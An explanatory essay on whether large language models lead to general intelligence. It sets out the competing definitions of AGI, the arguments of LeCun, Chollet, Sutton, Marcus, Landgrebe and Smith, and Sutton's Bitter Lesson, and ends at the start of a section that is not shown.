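# Are large language models a road to general intelligence? The dispute, its analogies and the record of general-purpose technologies

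## What the dispute is about

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that first learns to predict text and then, through further training, learns to follow instructions, reason at length and operate software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that could do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Almost everyone who works on LLMs agrees that they are useful. The dispute is over whether the work leads to AGI, to a dead end, to decades of further research, or to a technology like electricity, which changed nearly everything, but slowly.

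In July 2026, Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University wrote that current systems already meet a common-sense notion of AGI. His NYU colleague Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, disagreed, citing driverless cars, household robots and cats. That same month, LeCun told a technology conference why he thinks LLMs are a dead end and why he left Meta to build "world models", which predict how a situation will change, including in response to actions (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

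Wilson and LeCun could both have the facts right about what LLMs and animals can do and still disagree about AGI. An LLM can draft a contract, debug a program and explain a proof, which already makes it quite general in the everyday sense of the word. A cat can do none of this, but it can cross a kitchen it has never seen and learn from one bad landing.

### Two questions that people run together

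The dispute covers two questions. One is whether work on LLMs leads to general intelligence, and the other is how much and how soon the technology will change the world. An answer to one settles little about the other. Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that an AI need not be general to be extremely useful. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), who score models on their distance from AGI in *A Definition of AGI*, warn that the score does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy.

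People who see LLMs as the road to AGI mostly expect large effects within years, partly because a system that can do AI research could help build its own successor. LeCun and others who call LLMs a dead end think that improving them will not produce general intelligence, however useful they become. Another group treats today's models as early members of a long research programme, in the philosopher Imre Lakatos's sense of a series of theories that share a core while the rest changes. The computer scientist Andrew Ng suggested how long this might take in an older letter, *AGI Progress Report*, which called a year of exciting progress one year of "what might be a 50- or 100-year journey". Others, such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, regard AI as a "normal technology" and expect it to have major effects, but only as fast as firms and institutions can change.

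| | Large effects within years | Large effects over decades |
|---|---|---|
| **The present line of work leads to AGI soon** | Road to general intelligence | General-purpose technology with slow effects |
| **It leads there, if at all, after decades of research** | Long research programme | Long research programme; general-purpose technology with slow effects |
| **It does not lead there** | Dead end | Dead end; general-purpose technology with slow effects |

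The dead-end view takes up a whole row because people who hold it can expect office work to change quickly or slowly. The comparison with electricity works with or without AGI, so it takes up a whole column. Slow adoption by companies is therefore weak evidence that language models won't lead to AGI. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but that proof is also weak evidence about next year's productivity.

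The phrase "general-purpose technology" comes from economics and is unrelated to the letters in "ChatGPT". The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg popularized it in the 1990s, with three criteria that most later writers keep: people use the technology across most of the economy, it keeps getting better and cheaper for a long time, and it prompts inventions in the fields that use it, as the electric motor prompted new machines and factory layouts. None of the criteria requires intelligence, and the steam engine is a standard example. "General" here describes how many industries use a technology, whereas in "AGI" it describes the abilities of a single system.

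### What the name "large language model" covers

The first question has a moving part in it, because the thing that people call an LLM has changed several times since 2020.

Training starts with text prediction, or pretraining. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the network guess each token from the ones before it. If the network, with parameters $\theta$, gives the true next token $x_t$ the probability $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$, training adjusts the parameters to reduce

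$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The sum is smaller when the network gave the true text a higher probability. A network that has picked up some chemistry can better predict the next line of a chemistry textbook, so training to predict words can produce knowledge. But a model with only this training only continues documents. If given a question, it may well produce four more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

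Instruction training deals with that in two parts, which Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI, dates to about 2022 in *2025 LLM Year in Review*. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers and the LLM learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the LLM learns to produce answers that the second network rates highly.

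For a few years that was the whole recipe. Then in 2025 the laboratories added a major new stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model gets a task whose answer a computer can check, such as a maths problem or a program with tests. It writes out many long attempts, software marks them, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones, so nobody has to demonstrate the reasoning. Karpathy writes that models develop strategies that look like reasoning, in which they break a problem into intermediate steps and go back and forth over it. The stage added so much capability per dollar that laboratories gave it computing power originally meant for pretraining. The models of 2025 stayed roughly the same size but had much longer reinforcement learning runs. Raschka points out in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that pretraining is still the required foundation.

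Neither kind of simple forecast fits this history. The models got better at problems with many steps, which some people had expected them to stay bad at. But most of the gains of 2025 came from something other than larger pretraining runs, which others had expected to produce all the progress.

Tools and agents change what surrounds the network as well as how it trains. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software runs the search or calculation and adds the result to the text the model reads. An agent does this in a loop, trying something, reading what happened and trying again, sometimes for hours. Karpathy considers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the first convincing example of an agent.

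So a claim that LLMs cannot do something needs a date. In 2023, a careful critic could have written that LLMs cannot reason through unfamiliar problems and cannot store new experiences in long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues tested both abilities, among others, with tasks they adapted from human psychological tests. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0 out of 10 on each. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 7 on reasoning and 0 again on memory storage. Nothing in the 2023 scores indicated which ability would improve.

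Mathematics is the most extreme case. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, notes that OpenAI went from saying its models were good at grade-school maths to announcing that they had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in only three years. LeCun now makes an exception for mathematics and software development. He said in October that current AI otherwise reproduces knowledge humanity has already accumulated, according to Park Ji-eun's (2026) report for the Korean outlet iNews24.

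Chen and colleagues, four scholars at the University of California San Diego, object to exceptions of this kind. They write that a hypothesis revised after each success to predict failure just beyond it is a dogma and no longer a scientific theory. That seems right about some critics, but critics can fairly reply that if "LLM" covers whatever the laboratories add next, nobody could ever show that LLMs were a dead end, because every success would count in their favour. The claim that text prediction *alone* will not produce general intelligence may well be true, and since 2022 the laboratories have acted as though it were. A useful claim about LLMs has to specify the training, the tools and the time allowed for thinking, as well as the date.

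### What counts as general intelligence

The other loose term is AGI itself. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define the generality of a model $M$ as its expected performance over a world of tasks:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)].$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is how well the model does on task $t$, from 0 to 1, and $Q$ is a probability distribution that sets how much each task counts. If nearly all the weight is on written work, a current LLM scores well. If half of that weight moves to physical tasks such as driving and cooking, the same model scores lower. Much of the dispute about AGI is an unstated disagreement about $Q$.

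In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) use a generous definition of general intelligence. It requires breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. It doesn't require perfection, profit or a body (Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech). As Johnson explains in the university's account, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next requires gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the top requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judge that leading LLMs already meet the first two, and since few humans reach the third, they conclude that AGI is here.

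Hendrycks and colleagues looked at much the same generation of models and reached the opposite conclusion. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten abilities worth 10% each, so a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. A model with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90% and still fall short. Olympiad medals, to which Chen and colleagues give great weight, hardly count here because the mathematics tasks stop at calculus, and GPT-5 already had full marks for them.

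Even when the tests are fixed, the verdict can depend on how someone combines the scores. *A Definition of AGI* divides general knowledge into five parts, and GPT-4 got full marks in four and zero in culture. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports the plain average of these scores as 80 out of 100 and the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and so drops sharply if any of them is low, as 6.3. A true geometric mean with a zero in it would be zero. Replacing the zero with 0.0001 gives 6.3, while replacing it with 1 gives about 40. Penalizing gaps is reasonable if general intelligence means having no large ones, but a number this sensitive to a technical choice is weak evidence.

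OpenAI's charter has a third kind of definition: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This combines the two questions of the dispute, because a system could fail the test for reasons of cost or law unrelated to its cognitive abilities. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, objects that economic value is not a cognitive property. He took a common argument, that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Current systems could qualify as AGI only under the family based on performance on a chosen set of tasks. The economic family could not settle the question without evidence that AI was replacing labour on a broad scale. He chose the definitions and did the scoring himself,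 and newer models have since appeared, so the particular verdicts matter less than how they differ across definitions.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

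Psychologists use "general intelligence" in an older sense, to mean the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in LLMs. A single common factor accounted for 92% of the variation across four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among models released from September 2024, when the reasoning models arrived. The later group contains only four models, so the drop may not hold up. If it does, LLMs became less "general" in the psychologists' sense while they became more capable.

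LeCun would rather drop the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence isn't general either. They say people are good at what evolution needed them to be good at and can't see their own blind spots. In their example, Magnus Carlsen looks brilliant at chess only because other humans are so bad at it, and an ordinary computer program beats him. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, so real people can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Chen and colleagues consider the view that human intelligence isn't general coherent, but set it aside as too far from most discussion of AI and assume that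 humans have general intelligence.

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with the goal of a system that can *learn* to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and also at useful things that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it adapts to a new task. Under that standard, a list of things an LLM can already do is the wrong kind of evidence, however long it gets, and the comparison with a cat becomes relevant again.

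## The case that language models are a dead end for general intelligence

In April 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an audience in London that LLMs were useful but were "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" on the path to human-level intelligence. According to The Next Web's *Meta's AI chief* (2024), he listed four abilities that people and animals have and AI lacked: reasoning, planning, persistent memory and understanding the physical world.

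He has hardly softened his view since. According to Dina, he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and then raised a reported $1 billion for his new company, AMI. In a keynote in September 2026, he advised computer-vision researchers to stop working on LLMs, as shown in an edited transcript published by the Chinese technology site Leiphone (2026). The next month, in Seoul, he said that language had turned out to be easy for machines and the real world hard (ITHome, 2026, drawing on The Korea Herald). At the end of November, ITHome reported him as saying that training on text alone would never produce human-level AI.

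People who agree with LeCun can find LLMs useful and expect them to keep improving. They argue that LLMs could write better code and legal drafts with each version for years without ever becoming a system that picks up new tasks the way a child does. LeCun told the September audience that intelligence is what you do in a situation you have never met, and gave the example of a ten-year-old who can clear a table and load a dishwasher the first time anyone asks.

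Reasoning, the first item on the 2024 list, has held up badly, and LeCun now makes an exception for mathematics and programming. He explained in Seoul that these tasks have predictable sequences. That explanation is a bit weak, because although programming languages have strict grammars, a proof that no mathematician had found is hardly a predictable sequence.

### Text and the four-year-old

LeCun's main argument is a sum. A typical LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is roughly all the public text on the internet. At about 3 bytes per token, that makes 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second to the brain (two million fibres, at a byte a second each):

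$$16{,}000 \text{ h} \times 3{,}600 \text{ s/h} \times 2 \text{ MB/s} \approx 115 \text{ TB}.$$

So a child of four has taken in at least as much raw data through the eyes as the largest LLMs get from text that would take a person about 400,000 years to read. LeCun concludes that text is a narrow slice of what people know, and that a model trained only on text has no solid intuition for physics, cause and space. (Leiphone's transcript has the child awake for 60,000 hours, which must be a slip, because four years contain only about 35,000.)

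In 2024 LeCun said that the child had seen 50 times more data than the biggest LLMs, but by 2026 he had them about level. His estimate of the reading time rose from 100,000 years to 400,000 over the same period, so larger text collections explain perhaps a factor of four. Most of the remaining change presumably comes from a lower estimate of how much data the eyes deliver. The change doesn't undermine his argument, which depends only on the child's total being large, but the estimates vary too much to show how much data intelligence requires.

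A more serious problem is that bytes are a poor measure of information. At 2 megabytes a second, an hour of looking at a bedroom ceiling comes to 7.2 gigabytes, about as much as the text of 20,000 novels, but a child learns far less from the ceiling than those novels contain. A defender of LeCun can reply that repetition helps a baby learn what stays the same. LeCun points out that babies grasp in their first months that a hidden object still exists, and that they take about nine months to understand that unsupported objects fall. Writers seldom state such things. But this argument is about the kind of data, and comparing terabytes adds little to it.

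Children who are blind from birth miss the whole 115 terabytes and still become intelligent adults who can reason about space, causes and other people, so vision on this scale can't be necessary for intelligence. But blind children do have bodies. They handle things, bump into them and ask questions that someone answers, so intelligence may still require contact with the world.

Finally, the leading laboratories have mostly stopped building models trained on text alone, and current models also train on images and video. LeCun replies that LLM chatbots still cannot deal with continuous, noisy, high-dimensional data, such as video and sensor readings, and he blames the training method. He may be right, but his argument no longer depends on the comparison with a four-year-old, and the dispute is now over what a model should learn to predict.

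LeCun's own side has produced some evidence on that question. Language models and vision models, trained separately, come to represent the world in partly similar ways. If a vision model treats two photographs as alike, a language model is somewhat more likely to treat their captions as alike. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, measured this by checking how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours the two models share. They then trained a small text model to give similar representations to two descriptions of the same scene, instead of predicting the next token. It needed 42 times fewer training samples than next-token prediction on the same texts to reach the same score. With more data, a version with 109 million parameters scored 0.184, compared with 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion parameters.

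This result partly supports LeCun, because predicting the next token looks like an inefficient way to learn about the visible world. But the small model trained only on text, so text must contain a fair amount of the visual structure that he says it lacks. (The model did get indirect help from pictures, since someone or something had to know which descriptions belonged to the same scene.) Even a score of 0.184 means that the two models share fewer than a fifth of their neighbours, and a model that scores higher on this test does not necessarily reason better.

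### Errors that multiply

LeCun has an older argument, which he made in talks from about 2023 and which has nothing to do with eyesight. An LLM writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of what it reads next. Suppose that each step has a probability $e$ of going wrong in a way that ruins the answer. The probability that all $n$ steps go right is then

$$P = (1-e)^n.$$

If $e$ is 0.01, the LLM has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without an error and a 0.004% chance of getting through 1,000. LeCun concluded that the design of LLMs makes them drift away from correct answers as their answers get longer.

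The algebra is right, but it rests on two assumptions. The first is that errors are independent, so that every step is equally risky whatever came before. But an LLM could misunderstand one task in a hundred and get every step of it wrong, while doing the other ninety-nine perfectly. Its average error rate would still be 1% per step, yet it would complete 99% of its tasks, however long they were. Real errors fall somewhere between these extremes. They cluster in the hard parts of a long answer, which contain a minority of its tokens.

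The other assumption is that nothing can repair an error. If the system catches and fixes a share $c$ of its mistakes before they do damage, the formula becomes

$$P = \bigl(1-e(1-c)\bigr)^n.$$

With $e$ still at 0.01 and $c$ at 0.99, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to about 90%. An agent gets many opportunities to correct errors. When its program crashes, a test fails or a proof checker rejects a line, it tries again. Models trained to reason at length also go back over their own work.

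Even if both assumptions hold, the formula sets no fixed limit on task length. An LLM has even odds of completing a task of about $0.69/e$ steps, so cutting the error rate tenfold allows tasks ten times as long. Such a cut would be difficult to engineer, but the formula gives no reason to expect engineers to fail.

LeCun's argument still has some force where nothing outside the model catches its mistakes. An agent that misjudges what a client wants may misjudge it again when it checks its work, and a compiler won't detect the error. But this is a problem for some long tasks, and it does not support the conclusion LeCun wanted about LLMs as such.

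### World models and AMI

LeCun would replace LLMs with systems built around a world model. He thinks it is a mistake to build one in the obvious way, by training a network to predict the next frame of a video. If you point a camera at the corner of a room, the next frame depends partly on whether somebody out of shot is about to walk in, which the current frame doesn't show. A network that has to fill in every pixel uses much of its capacity on details that nobody could predict.

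His alternative is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). An encoder $f$ turns what the camera sees at time $t$, written $x_t$, into a list of numbers that describes the scene. A predictor $g$ takes that list and an action $a_t$, and guesses the list for the next moment. A simple version of the training reduces

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert g(f(x_t),a_t)-f(x_{t+1})\bigr\rVert^2+\Omega(f).$$

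The first term is the prediction error. Because the target is a description rather than an image, the encoder can leave out how each leaf moves and keep the position of the car. With this term alone, the encoder could describe every scene with the same numbers, which would make every prediction perfect but useless. The second term, $\Omega(f)$, penalises that collapse. To act, the system tries out sequences of actions inside its model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

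*From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, cites research suggesting that this combination of actions with predicted descriptions is what makes JEPAs useful for planning. It also cites a comparison which found that training a model to predict makes its internal states more informative about actions than training it to reconstruct the image does. But when the survey appeared, a version that can represent several possible futures had been studied only in theory and in toy experiments. The theorems in Balestriero and LeCun's paper also don't cover JEPAs with a learned predictor, the kind people use as world models.

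So the evidence supports an ingredient, and AMI is betting that it will scale up to a system that can clear a table. Leiphone lists rival approaches that are also called world models, including video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, the three-dimensional worlds of Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, and the simulators in which Nvidia trains robots. Even if LeCun is right about LLMs, one of these could succeed instead of his approach.

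### Skill and the ability to learn

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras and the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, defined intelligence in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Skill alone can be misleading evidence of intelligence, because a student who has memorised every past exam paper may get the same mark as one who understands the subject, until the examiner sets a new kind of question. An LLM has been trained on something close to every past paper, so its scores on familiar tasks are weaker evidence of intelligence than a person's would be.

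According to the technology news site The Decoder, Chollet separates two kinds of abstraction. The first is recognising that things are alike because their measurable features are alike. This kind supports quick intuition and perception, and deep learning excels at it. The second is recognising that two things work by the same rules although they look different, as when a programmer sees that a seating plan and an exam timetable are the same problem. Planning and logic depend on this kind. Chollet proposes a system that does both, in which a search assembles small programs to explain a new situation and a neural network suggests which programs to try. The network is needed because the number of possible programs grows very rapidly with their length.

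Chollet's view has changed, mostly at the end of 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on his first ARC-AGI test. In a statement that Simon Willison reposted on his blog, Chollet called this "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". He said that o3 could adapt to new tasks as no earlier GPT model could, and that people would have to update their intuitions. A year later, in the abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that large-scale *pretraining* had plateaued on true generalisation.

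These statements are consistent only because Chollet had narrowed his objection from everything people call an LLM to the idea that more text prediction would be enough. By then the laboratories had already moved on to reinforcement learning and long reasoning. Models have since scored highly on the harder tests he built next. He can still argue that LLMs learn inefficiently, since a person needs only a handful of examples to learn a new game, while an LLM has trained on much of the internet.

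### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, objects that LLMs learn by imitating human writing. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals by adapting one's behaviour, according to Jin Yezi's (2026) report for the Chinese outlet Yicai on Sutton's July speech. Sutton argues that an LLM has no goal and gets no reward, so it cannot tell whether it did well or whether what it wrote is true. He also thinks the supply of good human data is running out, and that AI should make its own data by acting and observing what follows. His examples of systems that do this are the Go program AlphaGo and the mathematics system AlphaProof.

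The complaint about rewards was stronger in 2023, before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became a major part of training. AlphaProof is also an awkward example for Sutton, because its developers applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained language model. A few days after interviewing Sutton on whether LLMs are a dead end, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous with each other. In his view, what a model learns from human text gives it a starting point for learning from experience.

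A better objection, from Sutton, is that most of this learning stops when the product ships. In ordinary use an LLM can take notes and read them back, but its parameters don't change. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, which fits his complaint well. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that "all learning is continual" and that the field is odd for needing a special word for it. He and Javed, his former student, argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so any agent's picture of it will be approximate and need constant updating.

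In July 2026 the two founded Oak Lab to build agents of this kind, and Sutton left Keen, the AI company of the game programmer John Carmack (Constantin, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, 2026). Their plan is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". In reinforcement learning, an option is a skill plus a rule for when to stop using it. Hu Hanyan (2026), who covered another of Sutton's July speeches for the Chinese outlet The Paper, explains that the agent picks out features of its situation and sets itself the task of learning to bring each one about. It also learns what tends to follow when it uses each skill, so it can plan in large steps without working through every movement.

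Any network that learns continually has to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. Sutton calls this "totally curable" with the ideas behind his group's continual backpropagation, a method that keeps resetting a few little-used units so the network can go on learning. The founders want to build a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts. Sutton told the July audience that he could not build OaK yet, and that AGI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

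He seems to have mellowed. In 2026 he called current AI very useful and said that LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. Nobody knows how to measure that share, so the figure mostly conveys his attitude, but it is a much more favorable judgment than "dead end". In an interview with Jin that July, he said that the past eight years had disappointed him because the industry had put human data ahead of experience, and that agents were bringing the focus back to experience.

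### Networks and symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who taught at New York University, has made a related criticism since the 1990s. In an early demonstration, he trained a small neural network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, and then tested it on odd ones. A person would see that the rule is to repeat the input, but every training example had ended in 0, and the network kept producing 0 as the final digit. Marcus argued that people can learn a rule with a variable, which works for any value, whereas a network of this sort learns associations that hold only near its training examples. He has applied the same argument to LLMs, and he expects them to keep making mistakes in unfamiliar cases however much they are scaled up. He proposes a hybrid, usually called neurosymbolic AI, in which networks handle perception and language while a symbolic part stores facts and applies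 rules.

Some recent evidence supports combining neural networks with symbolic search. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes a puzzle solver that has no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain the examples, and it took about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per task on ARC-AGI-2. It solved 13% of the public tasks on its own. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 32% on the contest leaderboard, more than either managed alone. Both are cheap contest systems, and the largest models do far better, so the result supports only the claim that symbolic search can find answers that a network misses.

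It is harder to say what would show that Marcus is wrong. A current LLM can write a program, run it and read the output. The interpreter that runs the program is a symbolic system, and so is a proof checker. Marcus can say that the laboratories have adopted his hybrid without giving him credit, and an enthusiast can say of the same system that LLMs learned to use tools. But Marcus wants the symbolic part inside the system, storing what it knows, while LLMs mostly use it as an external tool when needed.

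### The argument that it cannot be done

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further than the others. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which defends their earlier book, they argue that AGI is mathematically impossible on any computer. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, an organism in a changing environment, and they hold that mathematics can model such systems only in part. In their view, more computing power would not help because it would not supply the missing model.

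The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process that produces the values $X_1, X_2, \dots$ is ergodic if the average over one long run settles on the average over all possible runs:

$$\frac{X_1+X_2+\cdots+X_n}{n}\longrightarrow \mathbb{E}[X]\quad\text{as } n\to\infty.$$

They borrow an example of the opposite from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies your wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply your money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, then after 100 rounds the average is above $13,000 and the typical player has about 50 cents.

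They add that machine learning fits a model to past examples, and that its statistical guarantees hold only if future cases come from the same distribution. Human life keeps producing cases from outside that distribution, so even a model with excellent test results is not guaranteed to handle what comes next.

Landgrebe and Smith answer two objections well. The first is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. They reply that this shows a suitable network exists but leaves open whether training would find it, or whether intelligent behaviour is a fixed function at all. The second is that the brain is a physical system, so a computer could simulate it. Without claiming that the mind is more than physical, they reply that nobody could write down the equations and starting state for some $10^{26}$ interacting particles.

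The argument goes wrong when it goes from "no guarantee" to "impossible". A person who moves to a new country has no guarantee that old habits will work there, but mostly manages. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this intelligence. So a physical system that learned from a limited past can do it. To show that no machine could, they argue that we cannot model the brain. But engineers have often matched a human ability without modelling how humans do it, most clearly with chess programs. Peters's gamble doesn't help them either, because it is non-ergodic and yet anyone can model it in two lines. They admit that it does not generalise to real complex systems, so their argument depends on the lack of recurring patterns, and how far patterns recur in human affairs is an empirical question.

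Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on sequences of tokens absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is false, since LLMs have written mathematical proofs that were in no training set. They could exempt mathematics as the kind of orderly system that equations do capture. Their thesis would then concern conversation, practical skill and other open-ended activities, where it is harder to refute or support.

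They describe an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 programming problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of those flaws would have made models look worse than they were, because the tests rejected correct solutions. They conclude that such problems weaken the case for general intelligence but don't show it to be impossible. They propose no alternative system, and they think LLMs are very effective in software work so long as people review the output carefully.

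### Whether these views fit together

These critics could all agree that improving text prediction will not produce general intelligence, but they would struggle to agree on what to add.

LeCun's and Sutton's positions are the closest. Sutton counts LeCun's company among those founded on learning from experience. Yet in the same week Sutton called it extremely narrow to treat a world model as a low-level physics simulator, and said that a proper model should answer questions such as "if I take this job, will I be happy?" This criticism applies more to video generators than to LeCun's design, which deliberately discards low-level detail. The two differ more over how babies learn. LeCun stresses that a child under three months can hardly grasp objects, so it must learn a great deal by watching. Sutton points to the baby who tries out one toy after another, moving on when there is nothing more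 to learn from it. A company that follows LeCun can start with recorded video, while one that follows Sutton needs an agent that acts from the beginning.

Sutton and Marcus disagree more sharply. Sutton's best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, warns that building human knowledge into AI holds it back in the long run, while Marcus wants to build in more structure than LLMs have. Chollet is somewhere between them, because his search learns its own programs but starts from basic concepts. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that intelligence is impossible to build, AMI, Oak Lab and every hybrid will fail too, so any evidence for that view counts against four of the five programmes. The five cases against LLMs therefore don't independently support a single forecast.

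The critics' constructive proposals are more compatible than their views of LLMs. Nothing obvious stops a laboratory from giving an LLM a world model for physical tasks, a way to keep learning after release and a program search for unfamiliar puzzles. Sutton's phrase "quarter of intelligence" comes close to suggesting such a combination. LeCun's 2024 remark that LLMs are an off-ramp is harder to reconcile with it, because an off-ramp leads away from the destination. If a robot combining a JEPA with an LLM could clear the table in an unfamiliar kitchen, LeCun would have been right that text was not enough but wrong to call LLMs an off-ramp.

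## The case that language models lead to general intelligence

The case for LLMs as a road to AGI starts from the history of AI, in which simpler methods that used more computation beat programs built on human knowledge again and again over decades. LLMs are the latest of these simpler methods. They have improved at nearly everything people test them on, and where they seemed stuck, as with problems that take many steps, an extension of the same work brought further progress. People who hold this view can admit that current models learn less efficiently than a child and store no memories of their own, but they expect the same line of work to deal with those problems because it has dealt with most of the earlier ones.

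### The Bitter Lesson

The historical part of the case comes from Richard Sutton, though he is now one of the critics. In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods that make use of computation have beaten all others by a large margin over 70 years of AI research.

His explanation rests mostly on the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers nonetheless plan as if they will always have about as much computation as they have now, and on that assumption it makes sense to teach a program what experts know. But if the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years, and a method that can use all of it will probably have overtaken one that depends on its designers' knowledge.

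Chess is Sutton's first example. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. This dismayed researchers who had spent years trying to capture how people understand the game. Programs succeeded at Go about 20 years later, once they combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, some entrants that used built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. Early computer-vision researchers told their programs to look for edges and particular shapes, while modern networks learn nearly all of what to look for.

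In each case, built-in knowledge helped at first, then stopped helping and eventually hindered progress. Sutton concluded that researchers should focus on search and learning, the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving however much computation they are given.

Sutton picked these four fields himself, and he doesn't count the general methods that got more computation and still failed. His lesson is also only about which of two approaches will win, not how far the winner will get. Deep search beat Kasparov 29 years ago, and chess engines still only play chess. So the essay is a good reason to expect LLMs to outperform handwritten rules, but a much weaker reason to think they will reach AGI.

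Sutton doubts that his lesson counts in favor of LLMs. When Patel told him in 2025 that people use the essay to justify scaling LLMs, he replied that LLMs do use massive computation but also put in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make LLMs another case of a method built on human knowledge losing in the end. He and Khurram Javed have since called synthetic data "a big mistake" on Sequoia Capital's podcast. If they are right, the laboratories lose an obvious way around the shortage of human text.

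Patel asked why learning from experience couldn't start from an LLM. Sutton said that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad but always has been in practice. His explanation, which he admitted was speculative, was that people get locked into that approach. The history of Go is less discouraging than he suggests. AlphaGo began by learning from human games and still beat the best human players. AlphaZero, which used no human games, later beat AlphaGo. If LLMs follow the same course as AlphaGo, something better will replace them, but they could pass human level first.

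Training has also moved in the direction Sutton favours. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the stage laboratories added in 2025, is much closer to his idea of search and learning than copying text. Patel, in his later comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast, reads Sutton's lesson as advice to find the techniques that use computation most effectively. The laboratories can say they did this when they moved computing power to the new stage. Sutton told Patel that the lesson is an observation about one 70-year period, not a law, and need not hold for the next 70 years.

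### Progress in many fields at once

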